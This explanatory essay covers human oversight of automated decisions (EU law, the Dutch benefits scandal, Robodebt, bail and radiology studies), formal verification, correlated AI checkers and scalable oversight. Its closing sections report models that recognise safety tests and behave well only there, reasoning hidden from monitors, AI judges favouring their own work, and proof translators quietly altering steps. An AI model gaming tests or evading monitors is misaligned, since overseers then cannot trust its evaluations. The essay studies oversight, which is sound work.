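Opposing lawyers find invented citations because they gain by looking. When an AI system marks someone's benefit claim as suspicious, the claimant has no one with a similar incentive to check the result, and she may not know that the system marked her claim. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a member of the institution's staff to review the system's output before a decision is made. How much this protects the claimant depends on what the reviewer can find out and what they have the power to change.

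### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

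The word "solely" leaves a large gap. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives the example of a university whose AI system recommends which students to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, the rule doesn't apply, and critics fear that these employees will rubber-stamp the recommendations. European data protection authorities say oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's highest court closed part of the gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

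The rule may change. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) by AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office. The member states seem to have resisted. Their draft no longer altered the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

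The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. These include many systems used in public benefits, policing, hiring and medicine. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26, also on the Commission's site, requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them.

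Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Laux similarly criticized the 2021 draft for requiring effective oversight with little detail on how to achieve it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Laux notes that a group of two is too small to improve judgement by pooling opinions. But either person can reject a match, so the second can stop false matches that the first misses, unless both misjudge the same faces.

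These duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

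### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a system's decisions only if she has time to look at the case and knows both the subject and the system's typical mistakes. She also needs information the system lacks, such as what she learns from talking to the applicant, because otherwise she has little basis for disagreeing with it. She must have the authority to overrule the system, and using it mustn't count against her. Without that protection, she has a reason to agree even when she has doubts, because she can blame the system if she follows a wrong recommendation but will be blamed herself if she overrules a correct one.

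The AI Act names competence and authority, and "support" could be read to include time. It doesn't mention independent information or protection for reviewers who disagree.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2000s and 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, used from 2013, that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. An official then had to review the high-scoring applications by hand.

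The official reviewing the case received no information about why the model had given it a high score. More time wouldn't have helped the official find out why, and experience with benefits wouldn't have revealed that nationality had influenced the score. The official could ask parents for documents that the model didn't have, but parents often weren't told what was missing.

Officials' lack of power was an even bigger problem. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the full amount if they couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, even when the missing sum was small. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. An official who saw that a mother had made an innocent mistake could do little to reduce her debt. Internal objections didn't work well either. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority,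 advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but it didn't do so.

AI was only part of the cause. A fraud team had picked out many families without the model, including several hundred who used the same childminding agency. A better reviewer might have stopped some of the discriminatory selection, but the harsh repayment rule would have remained.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple averaging rather than AI in the modern sense. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned money while on benefits and calculate a debt. Staff had previously investigated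 about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The automated scheme handled about 20,000 a week and left recipients to prove it wrong. In 2021, a court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

### When overruling the system adds errors

Reviewers can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in psychology, law and philosophy, describes a hypothetical AI system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. If a doctor reviewing 100 of the system's diagnoses corrects five of the 10 wrong ones but overrules six of the 90 correct ones, 89 patients end up with the right diagnosis, one fewer than without review.

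In general, if the system is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *s* of its mistakes and spoils a share *r* of its correct answers, review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a* × *r*

If a system is 90% accurate and a reviewer corrects half its mistakes, she still lowers overall accuracy if she makes more than one in 18 of its correct answers wrong. If the system is 99% accurate, the limit is one in 198. Review can still be worthwhile above these limits if the mistakes she corrects are much more harmful than those she adds.

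Experimental results are largely consistent with this arithmetic. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

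#### Judges, officials and recruiters

US judges deciding bail often see an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied what happened when judges overruled recommendations based on these estimates. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and there was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have.

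A human sometimes makes better decisions than an algorithm. In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues varied whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but following the algorithm alone would have been worse. The trial covered one county and one simple scoring tool, so it is weak evidence about newer systems.

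Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of the fault, screeners saw wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Dutch officials, the screeners had the caller's account and the family's records to compare with the score.

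Officials don't necessarily defer to a machine more than to a person. In Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's experiments in the Netherlands, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. Another experiment didn't find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

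In hiring, human reviewers can easily adopt the bias in an AI system's recommendations. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't making real hires, so they had less reason to be careful than an employer would. But Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a related problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those given better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those given worse AI.

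#### Doctors with an AI adviser

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms (breast X-rays) to standard risk categories. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 main images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
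|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In an ordinary clinic, mistaken suggestions would be much rarer than 12 in 40, so radiologists might trust them more.

Yet a well-designed combination of AI and doctors can do better than doctors alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists.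 Extra detections can include harmless cancers, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening has missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the lighter workload caused harm.

MASAI used AI to decide where a second reading was most valuable, rather than asking radiologists to approve a finished decision. The review office does much the same when it uses its 90 full checks on the riskiest files.

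Other trials have found that AI does better by itself. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the chatbot GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, those with AI scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those without it. AI helped more in this trial because the system compared each clinician's diagnosis with its own and explained where they differed.

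Written cases favour the AI because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. In a clinic, the doctor can notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. An experiment with 180 radiologists by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues suggests that such information matters. Radiologists made better diagnoses when they were given the patient's clinical history. Giving them the AI's prediction didn't help on average, because they gave it too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had already seen. The researchers concluded that, unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to a radiologist or to the AI than to both.

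### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems look acceptable.

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed courts to use such scores, partly because judges still made the final decision. It also required a written warning about the program's limits. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, their having the final say is a poor reason to accept a secret method. Earlier evidence on warnings also gives little reason to expect this one to help much.

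A nominal reviewer can also reassure the public. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces its risks. A hospital could therefore gain its patients' trust by having a doctor sign every AI treatment plan, even if the doctor never changes one.

Green is also concerned about who gets blamed when something goes wrong. The software company says its product only advises, and the agency says its officials decide. The official who approved the decision is the easiest person to hold responsible, although she did not choose the system or set her own workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

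Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This requirement is stronger than the AI Act's, and the trials above show that such experiments are feasible. The requirement is harder to meet where people disagree about what a good decision is. Laux, who sees much in its favour, points out that avoiding deaths is an uncontroversial goal, but that anyone testing for fairness must first settle what fairness means.

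The evidence is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Allegheny's screeners noticed wrong scores, and a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. Both cases support testing each arrangement separately instead of assuming that oversight works or fails.

### Checking the overseers

Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and wants institutions to plan for it. He borrows the idea of *institutionalised distrust* from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust partly by distrusting those in power. Voters can remove officials, courts can overturn their decisions, and a jury has twelve members in case one is corrupt.

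Laux separates overseers who help make a decision, such as a doctor using an AI adviser, from those who check it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeals body. He proposes six principles for keeping both honest and competent:

- Institutions should justify their use of AI and test how well overseers perform.
- Outside auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on one client.
- Groups should make some decisions together.
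- No oversight body should have unlimited power, and others should be able to check it.
- People should be able to challenge poor oversight through complaints, appeals or courts.
- Institutions should publish how oversight works and what the tests found.

A benefits office that followed these principles might plant errors in the files its officials review, publish how many they caught, and have an outside body review a sample of decisions. An official who approved everything would then be easy to identify. An office that gave officials too little time would also be easy to identify, because even careful officials would miss most of the planted errors.

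The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on a client, but each new one has to learn the system. Groups may correct their members' mistakes or amplify them. Laux expects all the principles that apply to improve overseers' incentives, but is much less sure that rotation or group decisions would make them more competent. He also suggests that competition between oversight providers could improve their work. Competition could make their work worse if companies pay their own auditors, as in Shapiro's example of bond rating agencies.

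Shapiro's regress still applies to Laux's proposal, because somebody must check the outside body. But planting errors and publishing results at least gives journalists, lawyers and rival institutions evidence they can use. Nobody has yet tested whether the six principles together lead to better decisions.

### Being heard

There are reasons besides accuracy to want a human reviewer. Suppose an office stops a woman's benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She can explain this to a person, who can recognise it as a good reason even if the form has no box for it. Many people think anyone facing a serious decision is owed that chance as a matter of dignity, whatever its effect on the average error rate. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting how oversight could improve transparency and help people contest decisions.

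This argument also requires a reviewer with the authority to change the decision. If the official who listens can't restore the benefit, the woman has spent an hour explaining herself for nothing, and she may wrongly believe that somebody considered her case.

Appeals also use checking time well, because people who know they have been wronged are more likely to appeal. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If 20% of the people it wronged appeal, along with 5% of the rest, it receives 65 appeals. Of these, 20 are justified, so about 31% of the appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 10% of all decisions. The office could spend 69 minutes on each appeal in the time it would take to spend four and a half minutes on each of the 1,000 files. Appellants also bring information the system lacked.

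But 80 of the 100 people with wrong decisions never appeal. Some don't know that a system was involved, and others are too ill or too frightened of the cost. An office can help them only if it treats a successful appeal as evidence about other cases. Australia's government failed to do this with Robodebt. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court or apply them to anyone else, and it kept issuing debts calculated the same way for more than two years.

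## Can machines take over the checking?

A benefits office that can't read 1,000 files could have a machine read them, but someone would then have to decide whether to trust the machine. This raises Shapiro's question again of who guards the guardians. How much trust is needed depends on what the machine does. Formal proof checking requires very little, because a simple program confirms every step. Tests require more, AI reviewers still more, and monitors that try to read an AI model's thoughts require the most.

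### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, so checking a proof takes time and expertise. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

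A formal proof states every step in a language such as Lean, and each line must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier lines by a fixed rule. Suppose a proof has established that *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, and the next line concludes that *a* > *c*, citing the rule that *x* > *y* and *y* > *z* together give *x* > *z*. In outline, the checking program substitutes *a*, *b* and *c* into the rule, confirms that the proof has already established both conditions, and accepts the line. If the line were *c* > *a* instead, the program would reject the proof because the rule doesn't give that conclusion from those conditions.

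A proof-checking program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models (*Prediction*, 2025). If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A false proof could pass only if the checker were faulty, and the checker is small enough for experts to examine closely.

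Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument and runs to 13 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, a person would need about nine working years to read it. Anthropic has published the proof and anyone can run the checker on it, so the company's commercial interest in the result matters little here.

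People still have to examine what the proof assumes and what it proves. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A mathematician deciding whether to believe the result can read that short statement and skip the proof's 13 million lines.

### Proving the wrong thing

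Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a harder one can be misstated, using a theorem that says certain functions reach a maximum. A street of houses illustrates the problem. "Some house is at least as tall as every house in the street" means that the street has a tallest house. "For every house, some house is at least as tall" sounds similar but is trivially true, because every house is as tall as itself. A proof checker would accept a proof of either sentence. If a library stored the trivial sentence under the name of the real theorem, later authors might cite it as if it were that theorem.

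Errors of this kind are especially awkward when people use formal proofs to check an AI's reasoning, because an AI system usually translates the reasoning into Lean first. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such translators on deliberately incorrect steps. In one step, 3*ˣ* = 5 was supposed to imply 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51, but the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One translator, Kimina, restricted *x* to natural numbers, although no natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

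All four translators trained specially for the job often did this, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted a step would not know that the translator had changed it.

A software verifier can accept a program without checking that its result is correct. In the programming language Dafny, a program can include a condition that its result must meet, and a verifier proves that the result meets it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes Dafny programs for simple coding tasks. On one standard set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on their result, so the verifier had confirmed only basic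 properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a condition tied to a separate specification.

The other 98.1% were not necessarily worthless. A promise can be meaningful without referring to a separate document, and the example the model had to imitate contained no promise. But a company that advertised this code as "99% verified" would mislead most of its customers.

Even a guarantee tied to a specification may be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the guarantee is only that the result will be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 would meet that guarantee. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ties every program to a specification, but on two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed tests that the system hadn't seen.

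Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise the job takes. But the cryptography company Succinct reports a similar experience in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The main human bottleneck was producing the definitions and theorem statements, not the proofs, and most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and audit them.

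### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Formal proofs about software used to be rare because they took so long. Verifying the core of the operating system seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

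The project avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for crashes by feeding libraries huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. Claude turned the tests into formal statements and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash.

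A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. The work would have been useful even without the proofs, because Claude also reportedly found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 specific entry points to the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and phones have other processors and run differently compiled code. A program that never crashes can also be wrong. A library for reading documents would pass even if it always returned a blank page. For the compression program zlib in the Linux kernel, Claude proved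 the stronger result that the program follows the published standard.

### Proved but not understood

A week after Anthropic's announcement about Fermat, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presented a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

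The medallists argue that, in the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to do this slower work.

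Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. One of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's results in the same way. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because people wrote those pages and each author presumably understood a part, whereas AI could produce a new proof without anyone ever having understood any of it.

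The medallists' complaint applies to new results with a correct proof but no readable explanation. The Fermat proof is a poor example, since mathematicians had understood Wiles's argument for decades and Claude added certainty. The complaint also matters for checking, because somebody has to notice when a formal statement is empty or subtly different from the intended one, and people learn to notice this by working on mathematics themselves. Conference rules that make authors explain their papers may help preserve that skill. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation for human readers.

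### Tests and AI reviewers

Most AI outputs contain little that anyone could prove. The housing association could write a formal rule for adding up a tenant's arrears, but not for deciding when a legal notice is fair.

Tests are easier to write than proofs. A programmer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the answers she expects, so she has to trust that her inputs would expose any errors and that her expected answers are right. If an AI system writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose a tenant owes £500 every four weeks and the system treats this as £500 a month. The program will calculate a year's rent as £6,000 instead of £6,500, and it will pass the test because the test also uses £6,000 as the correct answer.

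AI reviewers don't need a list of right answers. They read a proposed code change and comment on it, as a colleague would. Duma and colleagues found that 58.8% of the AI-written changes that received any review were reviewed only by AI tools. Human-written changes were also often reviewed only by AI. In projects with both AI and human authors, the share was 52.9% for human-written changes and 57.6% for AI-written ones.

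*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, April 2026) analyzes 3,109 code changes written by AI agents. Its main comparison uses the 1,457 changes that received comments only from AI reviewers or only from people, without a formal approval or rejection.

| Who commented | Changes | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
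| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people, but whether a change gets merged is a weak measure of how good its review was. A reviewer who finds a serious fault should make a merge less likely. Maintainers also turn down sound changes they don't want, and merge faulty ones when nobody spots the fault. People may comment mainly on changes that interest them, in which case a lack of human comments is a sign that the project never wanted the change. Chowdhury and Ferdous note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

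It also examined the 98 changes that projects closed without merging after only AI reviewers had commented. For 60% of them, fewer than about a third of the comments contained words linked to important problems, such as crashes or security flaws. The paper treats the other comments as noise and attributes much of the abandonment to them, but it didn't count such words for the merged changes, which may have had just as much noise. To find out how well AI reviewers check, researchers would have to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers report, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

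### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Since AI reviews are cheap, an office might hope to make up for their weaknesses by buying several. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faulty outputs. Out of 1,000 faulty outputs, the first checker misses 100. If the checkers' misses are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so only 1% of the faulty outputs get past both.

Now suppose that half of the faults are of a kind on which the two checkers always agree, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Of those 500 faults, both miss the same 50. Of the other 500, each misses 50, but they miss only five in common. Together they miss 55 faults, or 5.5%. In general, if each checker misses a share *p* and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

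*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second checker catches only 45 of the first one's 100 misses instead of 90. Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps, because even a hundred of them would still miss 50 of those 100 faults.

Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI checkers share blind spots but didn't measure how many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, provides some evidence from a comparison of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An office that takes agreement between two models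 as confirmation should therefore treat it as weaker evidence, and may have to give it even less weight as models improve.

AI judges can also be biased towards their own work. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models compare summaries of news articles and found that the models tended to prefer their own, even when people rated the summaries as equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger its preference. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges also favour models similar to themselves.

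Checkers of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a classifier did much better than human testers, and the correlation between their misses was only about 0.09. The testers still added little, because they caught so few commands. An office can measure the overlap between two of its own checkers by planting 200 errors. If each checker misses 20, the number missed by both should be about two with independent misses and about 11 with a correlation of 0.5.

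### Helping people judge what they couldn't check alone

*Scalable oversight* is the use of AI to help people supervise work that they couldn't judge by themselves. The AI is meant to make the human checker's task easier, not to replace her.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. For example, an illustrator might ask whether she keeps the right to reuse her drawings under a twelve-page contract. If one model says she does and the other replies that clause 14 takes that right away, she needs to read only clause 14. The method assumes that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw. The students in Jones and colleagues' study found false arguments about as persuasive as true ones, but they heard only one side.

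Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software verified the quotations. Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. When AI models were the judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

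This setting suits debate because a genuine quotation can settle a dispute and the judges have no other way to learn what the story says. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than having the judge listen to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics questions, debate didn't consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone. A debater can also hide an error in an argument so long and intricate that the opponent can't show the judge where it is.

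In *critique*, a simpler method, one model points out faults in an output and a person decides whether they are real. In 2024, OpenAI's Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so here the person helped by rejecting false alarms.

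The crucial question is whether supervision still works when the supervised model is much more capable than its supervisor. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play games in which one supervises another, and rated them as chess players are rated. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed through a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% in debate but only 10% when the supervisor had to find a deliberate weakness hidden in code. These were games played by models much weaker than today's, so the percentages are a poor forecast, but they suggest that supervision is much harder for some tasks than for others.

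### Models that notice the test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which isn't always true. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing its most ethical behaviour to pass them. When researchers suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

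More testing doesn't solve the problem if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of ordinary cases but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 95% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of trials. There is about a 30% chance that 300 trials will all be clean, and if they are, testers using the rule of three would put the rate below 1%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

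Developers can also monitor models during real work, for instance by having another AI system read what the model writes as it reasons. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

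Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey wrote for in December 2026, is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some translate that activity into readable text, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and there is no known correct version to check it against. Researchers can test a monitor on models they have trained to hide something, because then they know what it should find, but it may still miss something a model learned to hide on its own.
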